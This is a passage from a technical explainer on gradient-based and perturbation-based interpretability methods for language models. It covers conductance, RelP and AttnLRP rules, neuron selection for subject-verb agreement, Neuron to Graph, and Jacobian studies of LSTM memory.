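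One solution is to build the requirement of real words into the optimisation. Each slot in the input holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the network receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings. The Gumbel-softmax trick adds random noise and gradually lowers a "temperature" to push the probabilities to concentrate on a single word. Across 160 randomly chosen neurons, this method produced five-word inputs with higher activations than the search through the captions did.

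The caption fragment that most activated one neuron in the visual network was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44, while the optimised input "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.46. Optimised inputs for this network rarely contain words like "a" and "and", so the network seems to ignore them. One could not learn this from the captions alone, because people write captions in normal English. In the language model, by contrast, the input that most activated the neuron that predicts "left" was "fest stares stares to their", whose last words form a grammatical lead-in to "left".

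Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried free optimisation on BERT, a transformer language model. For each of 924 neurons, they searched for the single input vector that maximised the activation and compared it with every word in the vocabulary. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word produced 1.28. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

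Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They may well be right, but the neurons they studied are outputs of the last dense layer in each block, where there is less reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful than inside the feed-forward block. They also used no penalty terms, and they acknowledge that their vectors might be adversarial inputs, which activate a neuron without reflecting anything it does on real text.

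The results were better for groups of neurons. Baeumel and colleagues picked a word, found the 250 neurons that it activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one input for all of them together. The nearest word was then the original word in 67% of cases, compared with none for groups of 10. As they admit, the procedure is somewhat circular, because the word determined the group. Still, the result suggests that Yuan and colleagues were right to optimise for all 128 or 512 channels at once. Yuan and colleagues don't report the cosine similarities, so it is unclear whether their nearest words were close enough to be informative.

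### Conductance

As with tokens, gradient times activation assigns a hidden unit zero contribution once the output has levelled off, even if that unit raised the output.

The score can also be too large. Suppose the output is $\max(y-1,0)$ with $y=x$. At $x=1.01$, the output is only 0.01, but gradient times activation gives $y$ a score of 1.01. The example comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who put the input slightly below 1. The example fails there because the gradient is zero, but their point is valid for inputs slightly above 1.

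Conductance avoids both problems by following the network along the path from a baseline text to the real one. The previous section defined the conductance of a token through a unit. Adding this up over all tokens gives a single score for the unit:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_t (x_t-x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}\,\nabla_{x_t} h_j\; d\alpha \;=\; \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha .$$

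The second form follows because, by the chain rule, the tokens' separate effects on $h_j$ add up to the rate at which $h_j$ changes along the path. It also takes much less computation, since it doesn't require the gradient of every unit with respect to every token. One only has to record the unit's value and the gradient of $S$ at a series of points on the path, multiply each change in the value by the gradient at that point, and add up the products. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this simplification to a 2018 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues.

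In the example, the conductance of $y$ is 0.01, which is the actual change in the output. More generally, the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $S(x) - S(x')$ if every route from the input to the output passes through that layer.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional sentiment network with 256 filters, which cover windows of three to six words. They switched off one filter at a time on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, and compared the change in the score with four measures of the filter's importance. They did the same with 100 photographs and an image classifier, using only the ten top filters by each measure. These are the average correlations they found:

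| Measure of importance | Sentiment network | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Activation alone | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Average gradient along the path, without multiplying | −0.43 | 0.49 |

The low correlations in the last two rows show that both factors are necessary. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so we can't tell from it whether the unit raises or lowers the score. In the sentiment network, many filters lower the score.

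Gradient times activation predicts the effect of removing a filter better than conductance does. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artefact, because switching off one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. But gradient times activation is still the better choice for estimating what a particular sentence's score would be without the filter, and it takes less computation. Conductance measures how the score built up from the baseline to its present value. The two measures differ most when the network is saturated, because removing any single unit may then change nothing, even though the units together produced the whole score.

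In one test, conductance did better than gradient times activation at finding filters that matter for a whole class of images. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few filters selected by each method. With five filters, the average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. They did not repeat this test on text.

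In the text model, nearly every filter had either mostly positive or mostly negative conductance across about 4,000 sentences, so most filters seem to specialise in one kind of sentiment. Many filters contributed to the output for each sentence. The image classifier was less redundant, and removing an average of 3.7 filters was enough to change its answer.

They also searched for filters that handle negation. They took the sentence "this is not good", found three filters with high conductance that drew on the words "not good", and then looked for other sentences where any of these filters had high conductance. They found negations, but also weakened praise such as "mildly amusing" and some sentences with neither. A similar search starting from "not bad" gave a cleaner list, with phrases like "never boring" and "never fails". They infer from these results that the network has filters dedicated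 to negation. The evidence for the "not bad" filters is fairly good, but it consists of example sentences. A stronger test would have been to remove the filters and check whether the network then misclassifies negated sentences but not others.

### Choosing neurons in a language model

Gradient scores are now a common way to choose neurons in large language models, where testing every neuron separately would be very slow. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model Arora and colleagues studied, has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons at each token position. Their task was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher score than "has", and the reverse when the subject is "secretary". The target $S$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

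Each sentence comes with a counterpart whose subject has the other number. If $h_j$ is a neuron's activation on the sentence and $h'_j$ its activation on the counterpart, the simplest gradient score is

$$(h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j} .$$

Because the score uses the difference in activation between the two sentences instead of the full activation, a neuron with the same activation on both gets zero, however important it is for producing a verb at all. The score picks out the neurons that carry information about grammatical number. Arora and colleagues average the scores over 300 training pairs for each of four sentence patterns, rank the neurons, and take the top $k$. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two separate units.

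They then check the selection on 40 new pairs per pattern. In one test, they keep the selected neurons and replace the activations of all the others with their averages over a dataset. If the selection is good, the model should still prefer the correct verb. In the other test, they replace only the activations of the selected neurons, and the preference should disappear. Both tests replace only neuron activations, so the attention blocks can still carry information from the subject to the verb.

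Arora and colleagues found that controlling the model's choice took about 100 neurons, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This was unexpected because many researchers believed that explaining a behaviour required far more neurons than learned features. Two changes to the usual procedure led to this result.

The larger change was to use the neurons' activations instead of the output of the feed-forward block. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the output, the vector the block adds to the hidden state. With the same attribution method, it took about 100 times as many output coordinates as activations to achieve comparable results. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate. Two models from another family, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, showed a similar pattern.

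This meant that selections of neurons had to be only somewhat larger than selections of the features learned by sparse autoencoders. The second change, a different attribution method, closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues first used a version of integrated gradients that treats the hidden unit as an input, moving its value from $h'_j$ to $h_j$ and averaging the gradient along the way. They call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. They then switched to RelP, which keeps the formula above but computes the gradient with modified backward rules that hold the nonlinear parts of the network constant. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients, and it found better neurons.

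The choice of method may matter less for larger components. On a benchmark for finding the important attention heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP and a method based on the ordinary gradient both had an average error of 0.08 on Llama 3.1, while two versions of integrated gradients had 0.10 and 0.16. So more elaborate methods don't always do better.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the agreement experiment without counterpart sentences during selection, using the full activation instead of the difference. Activations again needed much smaller selections than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. Working without counterparts matters in practice because most behaviours have no obvious counterpart text that differs in just one respect.

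### What interventions confirmed

For agreement, the replacement tests confirm the selection as a whole, because about 200 neurons are nearly enough to preserve the model's preference, which largely disappears without them. The tests don't confirm the individual scores or show what each neuron does.

To study the roles of individual neurons, Arora and colleagues looked at questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. They used gradient scores to select 257 neurons for this question, then chose by hand 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions, written earlier by another language model. They sorted the 23 into six groups, including one for Texas, one for the concept of a state, and one for producing the name of a capital. Then they multiplied the activations of each group by a constant and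 looked at the model's answer.

Five of the six groups changed the answer in the way their descriptions suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capital of another state. The group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer. The researchers chose the constant separately for each group, from a range of −4 to 4, so these results show that the neurons can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal activations. Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron from the capital group more systematically, varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value on all 50 questions in their set. For most questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

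Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the same approach in a smaller model, Pythia 1B, and treated the gradient scores as a "hypothesis generator". They identified 18 neurons and one attention head for subject–verb agreement. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. Replacing the activations of these components with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with their values on the counterpart sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to the model's preference on that sentence. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%, so the result isn't limited to the artificial patterns the researchers used to find the neurons.

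Yao and colleagues added a few neurons identified by a different method to those found with gradient scores, which gave them 21 candidates. They then removed three that made almost no difference, leaving this set of 18. They also found that other components, including a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition, carry part of the agreement signal. The 18 neurons are therefore a small set that accounts for most of the behaviour, and a different selection procedure might have produced a somewhat different set.

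## Computing which tokens drive a hidden unit

A unit-to-output map can identify the neurons behind a model's choice between "has" and "have", but finding the words that activate those neurons takes a separate calculation.

1. Choose a unit, the token position at which to read it, and its value before or after the nonlinearity. Together these give a single number, $h$.
2. Run the model on the text.
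3. Take one backward pass from $h$ to the token embeddings. The layers above the unit play no part in it.
4. Reduce each token's gradient vector to one score.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with gradient times input as the score and some changes to the backward pass, described below. It ignores the score of the start token, a marker that the model receives before every text. In an example from *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the LXT software library for relevance propagation, the start token of a prompt about cats and dogs has noticeable relevance for the output in the first layers and negative relevance later, although this token is the same for every prompt. Leaving it out makes a map easier to read, but the remaining scores may then add up to much more or less than the activation.

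For a learned feature, the backward pass has one extra step. If the feature is on, its gradient with respect to the hidden state is its row of encoder weights, and the pass then continues back through the model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* expresses this as a chain rule summed over many features, each weighted by its importance. Setting one feature's weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives the gradient for that feature.

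### The cost of many maps

One forward pass is enough for all the units, but each unit at each position needs its own backward pass, because a backward pass from the sum of two units gives only the sum of their maps. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons at each position, so a 128-token text has nearly 59 million maps. Integrated gradients multiply the computation by the number of points on the path.

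Forward-mode differentiation is a shortcut for computing gradient times input for many units. The score of token $t$ for unit $j$ is the rate at which $h_j$ changes as the token's embedding is scaled up. Forward-mode differentiation computes this rate alongside the ordinary forward pass, so one pass for token $t$ gives its score for every unit at every position. In principle, 128 passes, one per token, would cover all 59 million maps. The shortcut doesn't work for the gradient norm, which needs the whole gradient vector. For a handful of units, backward passes are simpler and take less compute.

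### Position and nonlinearity

A saliency map for a hidden unit is usually computed at the position where the unit is most active. A unit may be active at several positions for different reasons, and a map for the sum of its activations would mix these reasons. In a language model, tokens after the chosen position always score zero because information only flows forward.

The choice between the values before and after the nonlinearity matters less than one might expect. If $h = g(a)$, the chain rule gives

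$$\nabla_{x_t} h = g'(a)\,\nabla_{x_t} a ,$$

so the two maps differ only by a factor that is the same for every token. For a ReLU, the factor is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Llama uses the SiLU function instead, which is $a\,\sigma(a)$ with $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Its slope is negative below about −1.28. At $a=-3$, the activation is −0.14 and the slope is −0.09, so a word that raises $a$ gets a negative score. This is correct for small changes, because the activation falls a little further before it rises, but it would be misleading to conclude that the word works against the unit.

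Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the same hidden state, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies $\text{SiLU}(a)$ by $b$. The map for the product therefore mixes the maps for $a$ and $b$, and when $b$ is negative, the words that raise $a$ above zero lower the activation. If the combined map is puzzling, computing the two maps separately can help.

### Norm or dot product

The gradient norm measures how quickly the unit's activation would change if the token's embedding moved in the most effective direction. That direction may not lead towards any other word. The dot product is better for finding which tokens drive a unit because, unlike the norm, it has a sign. If the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, their dot products can also be added to score the whole word. The norm is more useful for finding tokens that the unit is sensitive to but that currently contribute almost nothing to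 its activation.

Some studies combine the two. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) multiplies the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then takes the norm of the result. With the embedding $(2,-1)$ and gradient $(0.5,1)$ from the first section, the products are 1 and −1, which sum to 0 but have a norm of 1.41. The paper cites earlier work in which the norm gave more interpretable scores, but taking the norm loses the sign. "Gradient times input" can therefore refer to two quite different maps, one signed and one unsigned.

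### Units that are off

As in the "not good" network, a unit that is off has an empty map, and so does a learned feature below its threshold. This is unhelpful because people often want to know why a unit did *not* fire.

The simplest remedy is to use the unit's value before the nonlinearity. The resulting map shows which tokens pushed the unit towards its threshold and which pushed it away. This works less well for TopK sparse autoencoders, the kind used in the clinical framework above. They keep only the $k$ largest features active, so a feature can be inactive just because others were larger. A better target there would be the gap between the feature's value and that of the smallest feature that stayed active.

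When a unit is off on a text, one can also compare the text with a similar one on which the unit fires. With the second text as the baseline, the integrated gradients of the activation add up to minus its value on that text, and they divide this drop among the words that differ. An all-zero baseline usually doesn't help. If the unit is off at both ends of the path, the scores add up to zero, and if it stays off along the whole path, every score is zero.

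Integrated gradients are more useful for the opposite problem, a unit that is active but saturated. An LSTM cell near the limit of its tanh function has almost no gradient, but adding up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual input still identifies the words that brought it there.

### Baselines for text

No word is neutral enough to serve as a baseline, as a black image can be for an image model. The usual substitutes are zero vectors, padding tokens and mask tokens, and each has problems.

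Besides corresponding to no text, zero vectors interact badly with normalisation. Before each block, a transformer rescales every hidden state to a standard length. A model like Llama adds no position vectors to its embeddings, so halving all the embeddings leaves the input to the first attention block unchanged, as long as they remain large compared with a small constant in the formula. Much of the path from zero may then give that block the same input, with most of the change near the start. Evenly spaced points can easily miss it. Checking that the scores add up to the change in activation would reveal the error.

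Padding tokens fill up short texts so that a computer can process several texts at once. Models normally ignore them, so training gives a model little reason to respond sensibly to one in the middle of a sentence. Mask tokens are more natural for BERT, which was trained to predict the words they replace. But BERT treats a mask as an unknown word to fill in from the context, rather than as the absence of a word. Language models that predict the next token usually have no mask token.

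Gradient times input also has an implicit baseline, the zero vector. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) instead uses the embedding of a whitespace token, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input token's embedding and the whitespace embedding. Unlike the zero vector, whitespace is something the model has seen, but it also carries information, for instance about layout.

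Using a counterpart text as the baseline avoids the search for a neutral word, but the scores then explain only the effect of the words that differ. If the baseline for "The secretaries near the cars" is "The secretary near the cars", every word the two sentences share scores zero, however much the unit depends on it. The unit's activation on the baseline is worth reporting, whichever baseline is used. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline shows whether the top words depend on the choice.

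### Fixing the normalisation

The saliency calculation for a unit in a late layer has to go back through most of the network, where plain gradients are often noisy. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm, the normalisation step in many transformers, as the main reasons gradient explanations of these models are unreliable.

The trouble with normalisation can be stated exactly. Llama uses a variant called RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state $x$ by its root mean square $r$. Doubling $x$ doubles $r$, so the result stays the same. Any unit $h$ that reads only the normalised state is therefore unaffected by a change in the length of $x$, which means that

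$$\nabla_x h\cdot x = 0 .$$

If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, gradient times input at $x$ always sums to zero, even when the unit is strongly active.

For example, suppose the hidden state is $(1,7)$, where the 1 came from the word "the" and the 7 from "cat", and the unit reads the second coordinate after normalisation. Here $r=5$, so the activation is 1.4. Gradient times input gives "cat" a score of 0.028 and "the" a score of −0.028. Treating $r$ as a constant gives scores of 1.4 and 0. Removing the 7 would lower the activation by 1.4, and removing the 1 would raise it by about 0.014. Treating $r$ as a constant is therefore far more accurate for "cat" and misses only the tiny effect of "the".

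### The RelP rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect rules of this kind for the whole transformer. These are the rules for a model like Llama, all of which leave the forward pass unchanged:

| Operation | Computation | Rule in the backward pass | Influence left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i/r$ | Treat $r$ as constant | A token's effect on the length of the state |
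| SiLU | $a\,\sigma(a)$ | Treat $\sigma(a)$ as constant | A token's effect on how far the neuron is open |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | Treat the weights $A_k$ as constant | A token's effect on where attention goes |
| Product of two values | $p\,q$ | Halve the gradient | None, but the split is a convention |

Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient in the basic version. For LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, only the division uses a constant.

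The last rule prevents double counting. If $p=2$ and $q=3$ both depend on the tokens, gradient times input gives each of them a score of 6, for a total of 12, although their product is 6. Halving the gradient gives them 3 each. With all four rules, and no constants added inside the network, the scores of all the tokens add up to the unit's activation. Arora and colleagues prove that the total stays the same from layer to layer.

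In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use these rules to compute their token-to-unit maps, so they block the gradient through the queries and keys, the vectors whose products determine the attention weights. Circuit tracing, which looks for the internal units behind an output and the links between them, often uses a similar linear approximation of the model.

Treating attention weights as fixed can hide a word's influence on the unit. Suppose an attention head at the unit's position gives a weight of 0.9 to a word with value 1 and a weight of 0.1 to a word with value 0, and the unit's activation is the head's output, 0.9. With fixed weights, the word with value 1 gets all the credit. But the word at the unit's own position supplied the query that set the weights. A different word there might have reversed them and made the activation 0.1, yet the original word scores zero through this head. A unit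 that detects repeated words could depend heavily on how the query matches other words, but its map would show which word's content reached it and not why the head attended to that word.

### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend relevance propagation to the attention calculation itself. Half of the relevance of each product $A_k v_k$ goes to the value and half to the attention weight. The weights come from a softmax over scores $s_k$, and if $R_k$ is the relevance that reached weight $A_k$, its score receives

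$$R(s_k) = s_k\Big(R_k - A_k\sum_m R_m\Big).$$

This is gradient times input for the softmax. Each score is a product of a query and a key, which each receive half of the score's relevance.

In the example, the scores might be 2.2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The first attention weight has relevance 0.45, its score gets about 0.1, and the query gets 0.05. The word that supplied the query no longer has zero relevance, but 0.05 is small compared with the drop of 0.8 that a different word would have caused. Attention is already so concentrated on one word that small changes to the scores barely change the weights. Letting gradients through the softmax therefore brings back the saturation problem.

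The equal split also makes the result depend on how the network groups its multiplications. If a network computes $(pq)w$, then $w$ gets half of the relevance and $p$ and $q$ get a quarter each. If it computes $p(qw)$, $p$ gets half, even though the product is the same. As we saw with DeepLIFT, this is a drawback when scoring input tokens, as a token-to-unit map does.

These rules require little extra computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies the input by a modified gradient, which needs only one backward pass. *AttnLRP* scores both inputs and hidden units with about as much computation as a single pass. It helps to check which rules a program applies, though. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks and left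 out the nonlinearity in the feed-forward blocks.

### Do the modified rules work better?

The best evidence for RelP comes from a task where the model must complete a sentence like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the right name. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from the other prompt, measured the change in the output, and compared it with each gradient method's prediction. For feed-forward block outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with plain gradients and 0.956 with RelP.

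RelP also did better in the seven other models tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which is consistent with the rules ignoring where attention goes. Plain gradients did especially badly at the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small. This is a problem for token-to-unit maps, since the gradient for any later unit has to pass through this block to reach the embeddings.

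These experiments measure the effects of components on the output, so they don't directly test a map from tokens to a hidden unit. The advantage probably carries over, because the gradient passes through the same operations, but the gain could be quite different in size. However, Arora and colleagues found no improvement from RelP for autoencoders trained on the hidden states between blocks. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than other methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, whereas *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between relevance propagation and the effect of leaving out one token at a time.

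### Splitting the forward pass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also holds attention fixed, but without using gradients. It splits every hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts forward through the network. At the start, each position contains only its own token's part. Attention then mixes the parts using the original weights, and normalisation divides them all by the original $r$. At every layer, the parts add up to the real hidden state.

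When the state $x$ is a sum of parts $x^{(t)}$, one from each token $t$, the value of a hidden unit that is a weighted sum of the state, $v\cdot x$, splits exactly into token scores $v\cdot x^{(t)}$. A single pass gives these scores for all such units, but it must store one part per token at each position.

The difficult step is the feed-forward block, where the method must divide a neuron's output among the parts. DePass gives part $t$ a share proportional to $e^{a_t}$, where $a_t$ is what that part adds to the neuron's input. The shares add up to the neuron's full output, but the choice of formula is rather arbitrary. If there are two parts, and one adds 2 while the other adds nothing, they receive 88% and 12% of the output. Even a part that lowers the neuron's input gets a positive share.

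Hong and colleagues tested the scores on a direction in the hidden state that indicates untruthful content. Adding false information to the questions they gave Llama 2 7B reduced its accuracy on one dataset from 57.5% to 10.2%. Masking the tokens that contributed most to the direction raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masks tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful. This is more direct evidence about token-to-unit scores than the RelP experiments provide. But the earlier method did better in two of the twelve comparisons, and they did not test gradient maps of the same direction.

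### Replacing one token at a time

The most direct method is to change a token and measure the effect on the unit's activation. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) do this for every feed-forward neuron in a six-layer language model. For each neuron, they start with the training texts that activate it most. In each text, they find the token where the activation peaks and remove everything before it. Then they restore the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least half its original value.

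Next they replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token. If $a_j$ is the neuron's activation at position $j$ and $a_{j}^{(k)}$ is its activation there after the replacement of token $k$, the importance of token $k$ is

$$I_{k} = 1 - \frac{a_{j}^{(k)}}{a_j}.$$

The score is 0 if the replacement doesn't change the neuron's activation, 1 if it reduces the activation to 0, and negative if the activation rises. If the activation falls from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75.

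The paper prints this ratio upside down, with the original activation on top, which would give −3 in the example. This must be a mistake, because its text describes a token as important if the activation is much lower after the replacement. The shorter workshop version, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), has the ratio the right way up and gives the threshold used to decide which tokens matter, a score of 0.75.

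Because the model runs on the changed text, the score includes the effects on attention and normalisation that the fixed rules leave out. The method needs one forward pass per token, and each pass shows the effect on every neuron. It works only for active neurons, since the formula divides by $a_j$. For an inactive one, the difference in the value before the nonlinearity would be a better measure. If either of two words is enough to activate the neuron, replacing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. The earlier trimming helps a little, because it may already have removed the more distant word. The padding token is as questionable here as it is for integrated gradients, and this issue affects all tests based on replaced words.

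Foote and colleagues then use a second language model to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, keep those that still activate the neuron, and combine the results into a graph. One graph describes a neuron that fires on "everyone" after "except". Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics card, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

A graph can also predict where its neuron will fire in new text, and checking those predictions shows how much of the neuron's behavior the graph captures. The researchers built each graph from ten texts and tested it on ten others that also strongly activate the neuron. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted firings that are real with the share of real firings that the graph predicts. The average F1 fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A simple list of the tokens on which the neuron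 had fired before scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers, so the context tokens and substitutes improve the predictions in every layer. The score in the last layer is probably low because the graphs were built from so few texts and because late neurons respond to more abstract patterns, which a graph of exact tokens can't easily represent.

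## What the gradients of whole hidden states show

Maps for single units can't easily answer questions like how long a recurrent network remembers a word, or how much of a token is left in its own hidden state by the last layer. For these questions, the target has to be the whole hidden state $h$. Each unit in the state has its own gradient with respect to a token's embedding, and stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix for that token, called the Jacobian:

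$$G_t = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t},\qquad (G_t)_{jk} = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_{t,k}} .$$

If the embedding changes by a small vector $\delta$, the state changes by about $G_t\,\delta$. In the base version of BERT, embeddings and hidden states both have 768 dimensions, so the matrix $G_t$ has nearly 590,000 entries for each pair of input token and hidden state.

The norm of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, summarises it in one number. A singular value decomposition gives more detail. It finds the direction in embedding space in which a small step moves the state furthest, and the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the distance moved per unit of step. The next singular value is the largest movement among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Suppose a state has two units, $h_1 = 3x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. The singular values are 3 and 1,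 and the norm is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. If both units instead multiplied their input by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, the norm would be the same, but the singular values would be equal. The norm therefore doesn't show whether a state mostly follows one property of a word or follows several equally.

Neither summary has a sign, because a whole state doesn't increase or decrease. The full matrix also takes a lot of compute, because each unit needs its own backward pass. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) therefore picks a direction $v$ in the final hidden state, such as the one that raises the score of a particular next token, and takes the gradient of $v\cdot h$. The result is again a map for a single number.

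### How long a recurrent network remembers a word

Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, used singular values to study an LSTM language model with 256 memory cells and 64-dimensional embeddings. They trained it on about 900,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus for language models. For each position in a validation text, they computed the gradient of the memory with respect to the word $\tau$ steps earlier. They then averaged these gradient matrices for each delay $\tau$ and computed the singular value decomposition of each average.

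The singular values fell sharply over about the first five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The remaining influence also became concentrated in relatively few directions. At a delay of 29 words, the largest singular value made up 16% of the sum of all 64, compared with 1.6% if all were equal.

Verwimp and colleagues also averaged the matrices separately for each class of words. They did this for a model that learned its own embeddings and for one with fixed embeddings from a separate program, word2vec, trained on 110 million words of newspaper text. These are the largest singular values at a delay of zero:

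| Word class | Embeddings learned with the model | Embeddings from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 |

Only the order within each column is meaningful, because the two sets of embeddings have different scales. Verwimp and colleagues found the order in the first column intuitive, since pronouns and nouns determine the form of the verb. But in the second column nouns come last, below conjunctions and prepositions, which is hard to explain in the same way.

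A delay of zero means the word has only just entered the memory, so the table shows how strongly a word affects the state, not how long the effect lasts. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, summarise the work as finding that the network retains pronouns for longer than some other word classes, but these figures can't show that.

The method can also track how well the memory preserves a specific property. Verwimp and colleagues took the difference between the average embeddings of singular and plural nouns and multiplied it by the averaged gradient matrix. The length of the result, divided by $\sigma_1$, measures how well the memory preserves this difference compared with the best-preserved direction. With embeddings learned by the model, the singular–plural difference was preserved slightly better than the common–proper noun difference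 at a delay of zero, and worse at every longer delay.

### Scale

The size of a raw gradient depends on how far apart the embeddings are. Suppose the embeddings of singular and plural nouns are 2 apart and the gradient in that direction is 0.5, while those of two other classes are 0.5 apart and the gradient in that direction is 2. Moving from one class to the other changes the state by 1 in both cases, but the raw gradient is four times as large for the second pair.

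*State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, a follow-up by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq, corrects for this by rescaling the embedding space so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction. If the covariance matrix of the embeddings is $DD^{\mathsf T}$, the normalised gradient matrix is $GD$.

With this correction, nouns and verbs ranked first, followed by adjectives, then adverbs and pronouns, and finally conjunctions, prepositions and determiners. The order was the same at a delay of 49 words, which is some evidence about duration. Pronouns probably no longer ranked first because of the normalisation, but the follow-up also used longer training sequences and fixed an error that had put two end-of-sentence markers after every sentence.

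Comparing the two kinds of embeddings shows the effect of scale more clearly. Before normalisation, $\sigma_1$ at a delay of zero was 2.66 for the model with its own embeddings and 0.55 for the one with word2vec embeddings. After normalisation, the word2vec model had the larger values, and they decayed more slowly.

The shape of the forgetting curve is more robust than the word-class ranking. It looked much the same with and without normalisation and for three random starting points. In an LSTM with random weights, the influence decayed exponentially and much faster, so much of the long memory comes from training. In a simple recurrent network, $\sigma_1$ was below $10^{-10}$ for delays of more than 20 words.

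### Averages that cancel

Both studies average the gradients with their signs, which lets opposite effects cancel. If a word raises a memory cell by 1 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, although the word matters every time. For any direction $v$ in embedding space, one can write

$$\lVert \bar G_\tau v\rVert = \big(\text{average of } \lVert G v\rVert\big)\times\rho ,$$

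where $\rho$ is 1 if the effect points the same way in every context and 0 if the effects cancel completely. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, who study averaged gradients in transformers, call this factor context coherence.

The drop over the first five words could therefore mean that the word's effect shrinks, or that it stays large but depends more and more on the words that came after it. The second is plausible in an LSTM, because those later words control the gates that the old content passes through. Averaging the norms as well as the matrices would distinguish the two.

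Cancellation also casts doubt on the follow-up's result about rare words, because Verwimp and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the occurrences of each word in the validation text. At a delay of zero, $\sigma_1$ was at least 3 for 99% of the words that occurred fewer than 10 times in the training data, and below 1 for 75% of those that occurred 500 times or more. The influence of frequent words also faded faster. In a fitted exponential curve, the influence of "the" fell to about a third every 1.5 words, and that of "congressional" every 9 words.

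They attribute this to rare words tending to carry more meaning. This may be partly right, but a rare word also has fewer occurrences to average. If the effects of a word in different contexts were unrelated, averaging 100 of them would reduce the norm to about a tenth, while a word that occurs once would keep its full norm. A fairer comparison would use the same number of occurrences for every word.

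### How much of a token remains in its own hidden state

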